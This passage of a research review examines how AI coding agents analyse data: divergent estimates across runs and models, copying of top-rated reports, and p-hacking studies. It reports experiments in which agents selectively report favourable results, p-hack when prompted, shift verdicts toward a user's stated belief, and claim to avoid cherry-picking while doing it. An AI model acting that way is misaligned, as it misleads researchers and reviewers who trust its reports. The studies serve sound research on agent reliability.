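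The agents' results split according to how they measured trading volume. Ninety measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. The price of SPY at least doubled over the decade, so dollar volume rose even though fewer shares were traded. Within each group the agents almost agreed, with interquartile ranges of 0.25 and 0.11.

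Every one of the 150 estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level. Someone who read a single report would have seen a small p-value and a clear direction, with no sign that another run of the same software had found the reverse. Averaging the reports would not help either. Using the typical figure for each group, the average is

(90 × 6.1 − 60 × 4.6) / 150 = 1.8

A rise of 1.8% a year describes neither the money nor the shares that changed hands.

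The agents were asked only whether daily trading volume had changed, so the two groups estimated different things. The instructions specified what to measure for the quoted spread, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. Gao and Xiao conclude that much of the dispersion comes from the wording of the question, which feedback to the analyst cannot fix.

The interquartile range also depends on how evenly the analysts split. Because 60 of the 150 agents counted shares, the middle half of the estimates spans both groups. If only 30 had counted shares, the middle half would lie entirely within the dollar group and the range would be tiny, even though 30 agents would still have found the opposite trend.

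### Peer review and imitation

Two AI reviewers, one running on Sonnet and one on Opus, scored each first-stage report and criticised its methods. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point between the first and second stages. But the changes had no common direction. Across all six features, 28% of estimates moved toward the median and 36% moved away from it.

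| Feature | Interquartile range, independent work | After peer review | After the top five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

In the human finance study, dispersion fell by 47% over four stages of feedback. The comparison is loose because five of the six hypotheses differed and the human study had an extra stage. It is also unclear whether review should have reduced dispersion here, since a good reviewer has no reason to push everyone toward either dollars or shares if both are defensible.

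The top-rated reports had a much larger effect. According to Gao and Xiao, these reports cut the interquartile range by 80% to 99%, but only within groups of agents that used the same measure, and only where those groups converged. Across all agents, the range shrank for three features, stayed the same for volume and grew for efficiency and volatility.

Of the five top reports, two measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one by the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares. Of the 60 that had used shares, 41 switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. If the agents had been weighing the merits of the two measures, most of those that switched should have moved in the same direction.

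On price impact, four of the five reports used the same measure, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative, the Amihud ratio, switched to that measure. This looks more sensible, but agents that were just copying the majority would have made the same switch. Gao and Xiao attribute the copying to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what they are shown. The instructions may also have contributed, since they described these as the highest-rated papers and asked for another revised version.

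The volatility estimates show why such convergence is not evidence of correctness. At first, only 1% of the agents made a separate allowance for the unusual years 2020 and 2022, but 96% did after seeing the top reports. Their estimates of the annual trend then fell from about 3% to about 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on whether they used raw values or logarithms. The agents had agreed closely on the first estimate, and each half then agreed closely on a much smaller one. Setting those two years apart may improve the analysis or may discard real volatility, and the number of agents that do it is not evidence either way.

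Agreement is more informative when analysts reach it independently. When 150 agents copy from five reports, their agreement reflects at most five methods. AI reviewers also chose those five reports, so if the reviewers favour certain measures, as Opus agents do when they run an analysis themselves, the final agreement may partly reflect that preference. Gao and Xiao did not test for this.

Independent agents can all omit the same check. To estimate the realized spread or price impact, an analyst has to infer whether a buyer or a seller started each trade. The usual methods are known to work poorly for a fund that trades as fast as SPY, but none of the 150 agents checked how accurate its own method was.

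### The same task for people and AI

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) make the most direct comparison in *AI "Errors"*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 carry out the original finance project, with the same six hypotheses and the same 720 million trades, and obtained 158 complete runs. The data are confidential, so the model never saw them. It wrote code from a description of the dataset, and a local program ran the code and sent back any error messages.

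| Quantity whose annual change the analysts estimated | Interquartile range, AI | Interquartile range, human | Median, AI | Median, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | −0.2% | −1.1% |
| Realized spread | 8.4 | 7.5 | −0.2% | 0.0% |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 | 1.2 | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Clients' realized spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | −0.8% | 0.1% |
| Share of client trades made with market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
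| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The AI estimates varied less than the human estimates for three of the six quantities, equally for one and more for two. Huang and colleagues say the AI estimates varied markedly less, and their strongest evidence comes from a second comparison. They matched each human or AI analysis to the nearest combination of standard choices and recomputed the estimate from that combination. The recomputed AI estimates varied less than the human ones for all six quantities. However, recomputing removes anything a team did outside the standard list, and Huang and colleagues suspect that some human teams had tuned their treatment of outliers to avoid extreme results. The estimates that the analysts reported are a better guide to what a reader would receive.

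The AI runs also used fewer methods. Huang and colleagues give details for market efficiency and clients' share of volume. For both, all 158 AI runs estimated the trend by fitting a straight line over time, while 58% to 60% of the human teams averaged the percentage change from one period to the next. About a third of the human teams worked with daily data, compared with at most 3% of the AI runs. Roughly a third of the human teams trimmed or capped outliers, and some left out the opening and closing minutes of trading, but none of the AI runs did either.

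Gao and Xiao found the same gap with different models and data, as none of their 150 agents averaged percentage changes. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they asked for an average change per year, which suggests fitting a line. Some AI analysts do use the human method, however. When Huang and colleagues added runs from three older OpenAI models, 169 of the combined 620 runs averaged percentage changes. All 169 came from the older models, making up about 37% of those models' runs, and none came from GPT-5.2. The narrowness may therefore be a trait of particular models more than of AI in general.

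A wider range of methods isn't always better. Averaging daily percentage changes can give absurd results for a measure that crosses zero. For example, a measure that alternates between 1 and −1 has no trend, yet it changes by −200% at every step. Huang and colleagues attribute a long tail of hugely negative human estimates of efficiency to a different flaw, the compounding of daily changes over a year. The AI runs have no such tail. Menkveld (2026), in a summary of *AI "Errors"*, calls this a benevolent AI error, because the AI departs from human practice by avoiding a human bias.

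O'Donovan (2026), in discussion slides on *AI "Errors"*, objects that the comparison sets repeated runs of one model against 164 different groups of people, so lower dispersion may follow almost automatically. A closer human parallel would be one researcher analysing the same data on many days. O'Donovan also notes that the human teams had to write a paper, which forced them to justify their choices, and asks whether a better prompt would have changed the AI's behaviour.

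### Differences among models

Switching models can change the answer more than rerunning the same one. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which shows whether one price change predicts the next. All of the Opus agents used the variance ratio, which compares price movements over longer and shorter periods. Opus agents were also more likely to take the logarithm of the quoted spread (86%, compared with 10% of Sonnet agents) and to measure volume in dollars (80%, compared with half of Sonnet agents).

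Gao and Xiao conclude that much of the dispersion comes from differences between models, but their figures only partly support this. The choice of Sonnet or Opus explained 45% of the variance for the quoted spread, but no more than 13% for efficiency, realized spread, volume or price impact. For those four features, most of the variation was among runs of the same model.

The contrast with OpenAI's models was sharper. Gao and Xiao gave the first-stage task to 35 Codex agents, and 34 measured trading volume in shares. A user who ran only Codex would see almost unanimous agreement that volume had fallen, while most of the Claude agents had found that it rose. The one Codex agent that measured volume in dollars found growth of 5.8%, close to the Claude figure. On the quoted spread, where the definition was fixed, each company's agents had a median of −6.2%.

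### Small choices in data preparation

Results also vary on much more routine work. Cui and Alexander gave models 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to combine the files, identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year, and test whether the rate varied with the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander tried six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with two styles of prompt and four settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. They ran each combination ten times, for 480 attempts in all.

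Runs with identical settings produced different slopes, sometimes with opposite signs, even at temperature zero. The conclusions varied less. Most runs showed no significant relationship, matching a human analyst's result, but a few would have led a reader to report one.

Most of the differences arose before the regression, in steps that a paper might not mention. The scripts sorted records differently, which changed the record that counted as a person's first appointment. Only some dropped records with no department, and some left out whole files or misread the years. For example, if someone joined a board in 2013 and was reappointed in 2014, a script that skips the 2013 file treats the 2014 record as a first appointment, which lowers the reappointment rate. When the models' rates differed from the human analyst's, they were almost always lower.

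This was one dataset, and the models could not see their results or correct their code. Agents that could do both might agree more. But in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested full agents on three datasets, including the soccer data, and found that independent runs often reversed the verdict. Those runs also differed in model and prompt, so chance alone may not explain every reversal.

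### Disagreement and error

Huang and colleagues use "AI error" for any systematic departure from the human results, without judging whether it is right or wrong. O'Donovan proposes reserving "error" for clear mistakes, such as faulty code, wrong units or an invalid estimand, and calling defensible departures "AI divergences". By this standard, choosing dollars over shares is a divergence, while skipping a year of data is an error. The handling of a record with no department name falls between the two, since dropping it and keeping it can both be reasonable.

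One result in the finance rerun looks like error in O'Donovan's sense. A tenth of the AI runs estimated that the share of client trades made with market orders grew by at least 120% a year. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it could not more than double every year for long. When Huang and colleagues recomputed the estimates from the nearest standard choices, every AI result fell between −1.1% and −0.1%. The standard choices therefore cannot explain the extreme figures, which more likely come from mistakes in code or units.

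AI analysts can disagree more than human analysts when some of the AI analyses contain mistakes. On market orders, the AI interquartile range was about five times the human one. This weakens Gao and Xiao's suggestion that dispersion among AI agents is a lower bound on dispersion among people. They reason that any analytical choice that divides similar agents would also divide human researchers, who have more varied training and incentives. That is plausible when the choices are defensible.

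Other disagreements may not be real. Among the Claude agents that measured efficiency by autocorrelation, those that used absolute values found a median rise of 1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%. Both groups could have been reporting the same change. Autocorrelation is zero in an efficient market, so a move away from zero in either direction means less efficiency. If autocorrelation goes from −0.05 to −0.10, efficiency declines, but the absolute value rises while the signed value falls.

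Gao and Xiao also propose using disagreement among agents to find questions that need a sharper definition, and they later used agents to map such choices in ten published papers. The volume result supports the idea, but disagreement between models does not always reflect ambiguity in the material. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored company earnings calls on 13 measures. If the models had disagreed because a call was ambiguous, financial analysts and investors should have disagreed more about it too. But the calls that models scored less consistently were not followed by more varied or less accurate analyst forecasts, wider spreads, heavier trading or more volatile returns. This suggests that some disagreement comes from the models themselves, though a null result is weak evidence and scoring a text is a different task from estimating a trend.

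## Do AI analysts lean toward the conclusion someone wants?

Readers can manage random disagreement among AI analysts by running several and looking at the spread. Results that all shift toward the answer a user hopes for are harder to deal with. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates two requirements for a reliable analysis: the analyst must be able to find the truth, and only the evidence may shape the conclusion. It notes that research on human analysts has tended to assume that people who publish in leading outlets have the ability and that outside pressures distort their conclusions.

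Pressure on an AI analyst to reach a particular conclusion comes mainly from the prompt. A user may mention a belief, describe a hypothesis as promising or ask outright for supportive results. Several groups tested these influences in 2026, often with a persona, a prompt that assigns the agent a belief or attitude toward the hypothesis.

### How selection distorts a p-value

Selective reporting means presenting a result because it is favourable and omitting the others. In p-hacking, an analyst keeps changing the analysis until the p-value falls below 0.05. An analyst who runs twenty tests of nonexistent effects and reports any that succeed has the 64% chance of a false finding calculated earlier, but a much weaker preference for favourable results is enough to mislead a reader.

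Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give the example of an analyst who has two possible analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is its p-value. The analyst nearly always reports it when p is close to 0 and hardly ever when p is close to 1. If there is no real effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the analyst reports this analysis half the time. Among the occasions when it appears in the report, the chance that p is at or below a threshold u is

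(u − u²/2) / (1/2) = 2u − u²

At u = 0.05 this comes to 0.0975, so false positives are almost twice as common as the p-value implies. In another of their set-ups, the analyst has six outcomes to choose from. It picks the one with the smallest p-value 80% of the time and one at random otherwise. The false positive rate is then

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^6) = 0.22

In both examples, each test is valid and the code is correct. Any choice that depends on the data can have this effect, even if the analyst isn't deliberately looking for a favourable result.

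Current AI agents are highly selective about which results they report when a user asks them to find something. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for a single persuasive, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 54%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had a rate of 88%. An analyst who had chosen one test in advance would have reported a significant result 5% of the time. Because the agents were encouraged to search for a finding, these figures do not measure how often they would go wrong when testing one stated hypothesis.

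Gunsilius and colleagues measure selection on real data by rerunning the agent on subsamples of the dataset. They first run the code of the reported analysis on many random subsamples and call a subsample favourable if its p-value is at least as small as the reported one. Then they give the agent its original prompt with favourable and unfavourable subsamples, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. To correct the reported p-value, they multiply it by the agent's rate of choosing that analysis on favourable subsamples divided by its overall rate. In an invented example, if an agent chooses the analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples and 30% overall, the multiplier is 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06.

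In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate back to near 5%. It relies on the agent describing its own analysis accurately, and it cannot account for a user who rewrites the prompt after seeing the first results, because nobody can rerun the user's decisions from scratch.

Results on real datasets were mixed. When asked for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known minimum-wage study's data, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis if that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification whatever the subsample showed. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it has avoided cherry-picking is therefore poor evidence that it has. Some agents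 also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because the set of tests the agent adjusts for also depends on the data.

### Instructions to find support

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* reports the largest experiment on steering. Besides the question about soccer referees and red cards, it tested whether AI assistance slows programmers and whether people who watch more television news have policy positions closer to their declared ideology. Each task fixed the estimand, so the agents could not disagree simply by measuring different things. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu ran two Claude models and two Qwen models, all from 2025, a total of 4,946 times.

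The study used five personas. One treated the hypothesis as implausible, one was neutral and one treated it as plausible. The other two told the agent to search for specifications that favoured the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose steadily from the sceptical persona to the most extreme one, and all four models showed this trend. The difference between those two personas was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. The difference was modest between the personas that merely doubted or believed the hypothesis.

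In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested the two leading commercial agents for p-hacking in 640 sessions. Miao, Pritchard and Zou, in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), interpret that experiment and the one by Bertran and colleagues as showing that explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary or mildly slanted wording shifted the results only a little.

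Leaning toward a wanted answer can raise accuracy if that answer is right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on recomputing published results. When the prompt nudged them to look for a specification close to the original, Codex's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, and Claude Code's from 93.4% to 94.1%. But the blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports that the nudge also made Codex worse at recognising published findings that could not be reproduced, with its success rate falling from 90% to 60%.

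Suppose a fifth of published findings cannot be reproduced, and the agent endorses every one that it fails to identify as such. The nudge would then raise the share of wrong endorsements from about 4% to about 12%, even though the agent's accuracy on sound findings improved. Someone who tested the agent only on sound findings would conclude that the nudge helped.

### Estimates and verdicts

An analyst can lean toward a conclusion when choosing what to estimate or when interpreting the estimates. The immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues could distinguish the two because it recorded every estimate as well as each run's verdict. The instruction to favour the hypothesis raised Claude Code's "support" verdicts from 2 in 20 runs to 18 in 20, but it barely changed the estimates. The share of statistical models in a typical run that found a significant effect in the expected direction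 rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change within the margin of error.

Codex received the same instruction and hardly reacted. Its "support" verdicts rose from 3 to 5 of 20 runs, and its share of significant effects in the expected direction rose from 23.4% to 24.7%. One agent's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to another's. The choice of output to examine also matters, because a tester who compared only the estimates would conclude that the instruction had almost no effect on either agent.

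Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change to a lack of decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results will count as support, for example that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. Eleven of the 20 plans contained such a rule under the neutral prompt, and eight did under the instruction to favour the hypothesis. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell more, from 10 of 20 to 2 of 20. They found only three runs that actively loosened a criterion. One treated a p-value of 0.10 as good enough, and another counted how many effects pointed in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant.

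Missing rules can explain only part of the change. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule in the plan reached a "support" verdict. Under the instruction, 18 runs reached that verdict, and at most 12 of them had no rule. So at least six of the eight runs with a rule still declared support. Either those rules were easier to satisfy or the agent did not apply them. Strict rules that required a certain number of significant coefficients did become rarer, falling from six plans to two. A written rule seems to protect a verdict from bias only if the rule is strict and somebody checks that the conclusion follows from it.

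Claude Code also reached its verdicts partly because it was following an instruction that asked for the results that fitted best. Unlike the user who typed that instruction, a colleague who later received only the conclusion would not know how to interpret it.

Human analysts' conclusions also don't always match their estimates. Among the 73 human teams, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Nobody has given human teams the same instruction to favour the hypothesis, so it is unknown whether their estimates would stay as steady as Claude Code's.

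### What a stated belief can do

Many researchers mention to an AI assistant what they expect to find, though few would tell it to cherry-pick. Miao and colleagues tested whether mentioning an expectation is enough to sway the analysis. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, they gave 20 Claude Code agents running Sonnet 4.6 one belief and another 20 the opposing one, for a total of 160 analyses. They gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result.

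Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, recorded the results and its reasons, and used them to decide what to try next. At the end it had to choose one of the 100 models as its main finding.

Agents with the anti-immigration persona tended to report that immigration lowers support for welfare, while those with the pro-immigration persona tended to report that it raises support. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, or two percentage points in the predicted change in support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The gap was 0.028 among 42 human teams with opposing prior beliefs, so the agents reproduced about 72% of it.

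The agents' gap in statistical significance was far larger than the human one. A Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as significant. The average Z statistics of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7, about nine times the human gap of 0.6, so a reader would have seen two confident and contradictory findings. Since the agents' estimates were closer together than the human teams', the larger gap in Z statistics suggests that the agents reported much smaller standard errors.

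The beliefs also had an effect when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey waves, which destroys any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still ended up 0.008 apart. The gap also persisted when the researchers replaced Claude Code with Codex, running GPT-5.4, and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. Agents on the other three questions diverged in the same way.

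Because the agents logged all 100 models, Miao and colleagues could see when the gap between agents with opposing beliefs appeared. The agents' results were nearly the same in the first round, then moved further apart from round to round as they explored different kinds of analysis. The gap widened again at the end, when the agents chose models that suited their beliefs better than the average model of the last round. Both the exploration and the final choice contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

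The written reasoning in the logs suggests how the searches diverged. Two agents, one with an anti-immigration persona and one with a pro-immigration persona, ran similar simple regressions, and each found a slight negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took the association as evidence. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the comparison and decided to control for them. That objection is a good one that a referee would probably raise too, but it was applied in a biased way because only the agent that found the result unwelcome raised it.

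Some choices also made one answer more likely. Analyses that used the stock of immigrants mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the flow were more likely to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had about twice the odds of using a flow measure as agents with the anti-immigration persona. Each choice was defensible, so a reader can detect the preference only by comparing many runs.

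### Why the results on belief differ

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested the effect of stating a belief, using the same survey and a similar question, and found almost none. When they told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the average estimate of both Claude Code and Codex barely changed, moving from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, in the opposite direction from the belief. "Support" verdicts rose by amounts that chance could easily produce.

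| Analysts | Belief alone | Instruction to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, four models | Modest difference in support between the sceptical and the favourable belief | 34 to 66 points more support than with the sceptical belief |
| Miao and colleagues, Claude Code | Estimates 0.020 apart for opposing beliefs | Not tested |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code | Estimates unchanged; support from 2 to 5 runs in 20 | Estimates nearly unchanged; support from 2 to 18 runs in 20 |
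| Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex | Estimates unchanged; support from 3 to 4 runs in 20 | Estimates nearly unchanged; support from 3 to 5 runs in 20 |
| Human teams, immigration data | Estimates 0.028 apart for opposing beliefs | No comparable experiment |

The most likely explanation is the way the agents had to search. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, agents wrote a plan before running any code and then reported all their estimates. In the one by Miao and colleagues, agents looked at their results nine times and adjusted their approach each time, and they were reminded of their viewpoint at the start of every round. Opposing beliefs made almost no difference in the first round, so if the experiment had stopped there, it would have looked much like the one by Alizadeh and colleagues. A belief may have little effect until the agent sees results that it can accept or explain away.

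Having to choose one model out of 100 probably widened the gap, but it cannot fully explain it, because the models from the tenth round already differed before the agents chose. The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* also had to report one primary estimate, yet a belief on its own affected them only modestly. They were free to try several analyses but were not required to go through ten rounds.

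The two experiments also measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every model a run produced, so their estimates would not show a tendency to emphasise the favourable ones. The verdicts could have shown it, but their small rises are consistent with a weak effect or none. With 20 runs in each condition, only a large change would have been distinguishable from chance.

The size of the contrast also matters. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. If each opposing belief accounts for half of the gap, Alizadeh and colleagues were looking for an effect half as large. Miao and colleagues also used more forceful personas, which gave reasons for the belief and encouraged the agent to approach the analysis from that perspective and rely on its own sense of which findings were credible. These instructions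 go somewhat beyond "belief alone", but they are still far from a request for a particular result.

Finally, Alizadeh and colleagues used newer models (Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) than Miao and colleagues (Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4), and newer models may resist such cues better. To settle the matter, researchers would have to vary the number of rounds, or require a plan in advance, while keeping the model and persona the same. None of these experiments did that.

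### Human analysts and their beliefs

Analyses of the same immigration study differ on whether human analysts' prior beliefs are related to their results, so the evidence on people is less clear than the 0.028 gap suggests. Bertran and colleagues note that prior beliefs were not strongly associated with analysts' results in that study or in the study of red cards. They see a parallel with their agents, which a belief affected much less than an instruction to search did. The 0.028 gap comes from Borjas and Breznau's later reanalysis of the immigration study, which found that researchers' ideology did predict their estimates.

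Part of the reason may be how the teams were sorted. Miao and colleagues labelled a team "anti-immigration" if it had expected the hypothesis to be true, but someone can expect immigration to weaken support for welfare and still favour immigration. Alizadeh and colleagues instead sorted the teams by their attitude to immigration policy and compared the most restrictive third with the middle third. The average estimate was −0.013 standard deviations in the restrictive group and −0.001 in the middle group. Significant negative effects made up 28% of the restrictive group's results and 25% of the middle group's. Two of the 24 teams in each group concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. In this comparison, the human teams' views were related to their estimates but had no visible relation to their verdicts. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern when it was instructed to favour the hypothesis.

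Human teams also came with their own beliefs, whereas the experimenters assigned the agents theirs. Teams with different views on immigration may also differ in training or academic discipline, which could explain some of their 0.028 gap. Such differences cannot explain the agents' gap, because both groups of agents had the same data, model and task. The 72% figure therefore compares an effect of belief with an association that may have several causes.

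AI agents only sometimes reach a favoured conclusion in the same way people do. According to Borjas and Breznau, anti-immigration teams tended to combine the stock of immigrants with a narrower set of countries, while pro-immigration teams more often used flows and a broader set. Miao and colleagues' agents showed the same preference about stocks and flows. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents did not follow the human pattern. When given an anti-immigration belief, Claude Code mostly added countries, and Codex mostly made its models more elaborate. Neither agent's changes were reliably related to the human ones across the eight choices through which human teams' views had affected their estimates. A reviewer who knows how biased people tend to analyse these data might therefore not recognise a biased agent.

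### What reviewers noticed

Reviewers can catch steering when it leads to bad methods. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run and passed 67% of them. It rejected 23% of the runs with the neutral persona and about the same share of runs where the persona only held a belief. It rejected 53% and 57% of the runs with the two personas that sought confirmation. Its comments on these runs often mentioned overstated conclusions and searches through many specifications.

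The models responded differently to pressure. The auditor rejected 48% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs under the most extreme persona and 5% under the neutral one. For Qwen3 Coder, the figures were 84% and 29%. One of the analysts was the same model as the auditor, which may have affected how leniently the auditor judged that analyst's runs.

Removing the rejected runs reduced but did not eliminate the difference in support between personas. If half of a set of reports came from agents with the neutral persona and half from agents told to p-hack, the auditor would pass 77% of the first group and 43% of the second. Of the reports that passed, 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.77) = 36% would come from agents told to p-hack. Not all of these would be misleading, since an agent that searches for support may end up with a sound analysis, but a reader could learn little from the auditor's approval about how the agent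 had found it.

Reviewers found even less to object to when agents were given only a belief. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer, Codex with GPT-5.4, judge whether each of their 160 final analyses contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. It passed 137, or 86%, and the rate did not differ significantly between agents given opposing beliefs. Their comparisons of agents' estimates use only the analyses that passed. People with PhD-level statistical training then judged 40 of the analyses, three people to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. Thirty-one of the 40 passed with a majority of their three reviewers.

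These pass rates probably overstate the quality of the agents' unaided work, because another AI agent had checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary before the review. The reviewers also agreed with one another only weakly. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%, which Miao and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. But if the AI passed 86% of these 40 analyses, as it did of the whole set, that is about the agreement expected by chance, since two judges who passed 86% and 78% of the analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time. The reviews are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that these analyses were sound, and some of the opposing conclusions may rest on errors that the reviewers missed.

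Even a perfect reviewer could not have detected the selection, because the summary provided for review did not mention the other 99 models. Both the AI and the human reviewers saw a structured summary of the chosen analysis, which described the outcome, sample, control variables and method in about as much detail as a published paper gives. They had to decide whether a competent researcher could defend that analysis.

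An analysis of this kind took an agent about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. For around $34, a user could commission 20 of them and keep the one they liked best, adding a second round of selection to the agent's own. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, that shows where a reported result falls among the results of other defensible analyses of the same data. Calculating it requires generating those other analyses or obtaining the logs in which the agents recorded them.

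## Which errors do AI analysts share with people and with one another?

AI analysts can also misjudge evidence when nobody has given them a belief or a goal. They run on language models that learned from human writing, so they may have picked up human mistakes in reasoning. Psychologists and economists have documented many such mistakes, and several groups have repeated the classic experiments with models instead of people.

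### Classic tests of judgement

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 questions from psychology, 100 times each. They classed an answer as rational if it followed the standard economic theory of choice or the laws of probability, human-like if it repeated the mistake most people made in the original experiment, and "other" if it did neither.

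Six of the questions were about preferences. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people take the certain $500. In a second version, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, and most people gamble. Both versions offer the same final outcomes, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cares only about final wealth should choose the same way each time.

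The large models often answered the six preference questions as people do. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. The models were more often right on the other ten questions, which were about beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. Newer and larger models were more rational about beliefs but less rational about preferences.

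Beliefs matter more than preferences in most data analysis, so this is fairly encouraging. But the models are several generations old, and the questions are famous enough that a model may have learned the right answers from textbooks.

A forecasting task is harder to answer from memory. Bini and colleagues gave it only to the six models that could read images. Each saw a chart of 40 past values of a random series and predicted later ones. The series followed the rule

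x(t) = ρ·x(t − 1) + random shock

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of one value persists into the next. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 30. The best forecast for five steps ahead is only about 4 (50 × 0.6^5), because the influence of the present value fades. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is. Someone who took it to be 0.8 would predict 40 and 16.

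The large models' next-step forecasts were close to correct, while the smaller models overestimated persistence, as people do. The large models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them what kind of process had produced the series made their next-step forecasts worse, although the same information had made no difference to people.

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by telling the models to act as rational investors, but this raised the share of rational answers by only 3% to 4%. When they added a summary of the research on human biases and told the models to avoid those biases, rational answers to three of the preference questions fell by about 29%.

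### Following a human expert

An AI analyst that reads other people's work may adopt their opinions. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 reports in which a stock analyst rated a company bullish (likely to do well), neutral or bearish (likely to do badly). The analysts chose "bullish" 72% of the time and "bearish" 0.3% of the time. Based on later stock returns, 30% of the companies deserved "bullish", 30% "bearish" and 40% "neutral". The analysts were right 33% of the time, less than the 40% they would have achieved by rating every company neutral.

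Hu and Zhao had models read each report and give their own rating, with or without the opening sentence that stated the analyst's rating. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 94.6% of the time when the sentence was included and 87.4% when it was removed. Agreement was high even without the sentence, probably because the rest of the report still contained the analyst's arguments.

In a third version, Hu and Zhao replaced the real rating with a false one. GPT-5 gave the false rating 33.5% of the time, and other models did so between 11% and 60% of the time. Some of these matches could be coincidence, since a model might have disagreed with the analyst without seeing the false rating. GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases when it saw no rating, so coincidence can explain at most about 12.6 of its 33.5 percentage points. The false rating probably accounts for the other 21.

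Withholding the analyst's rating barely improved GPT-5's accuracy, which was 33.0% with the rating and 33.6% without it. Removing every strongly opinionated sentence raised accuracy to 34.2%, still below the 40% that GPT-5 would have scored by always answering "neutral". Hu and Zhao did not show the false ratings to people, so their experiment does not show whether models follow an expert more readily than human readers do.

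### Traders that stay calm

Experimental markets provide evidence against the idea that AI analysts generally make the same errors as people. In a classic design, each trader starts with cash and four shares. Each period, cash earns 5% interest and each share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. At the end, the organisers buy back every share for 14. The average payment is 0.7, and 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout. Human traders often push the price far above 14 before it crashes.

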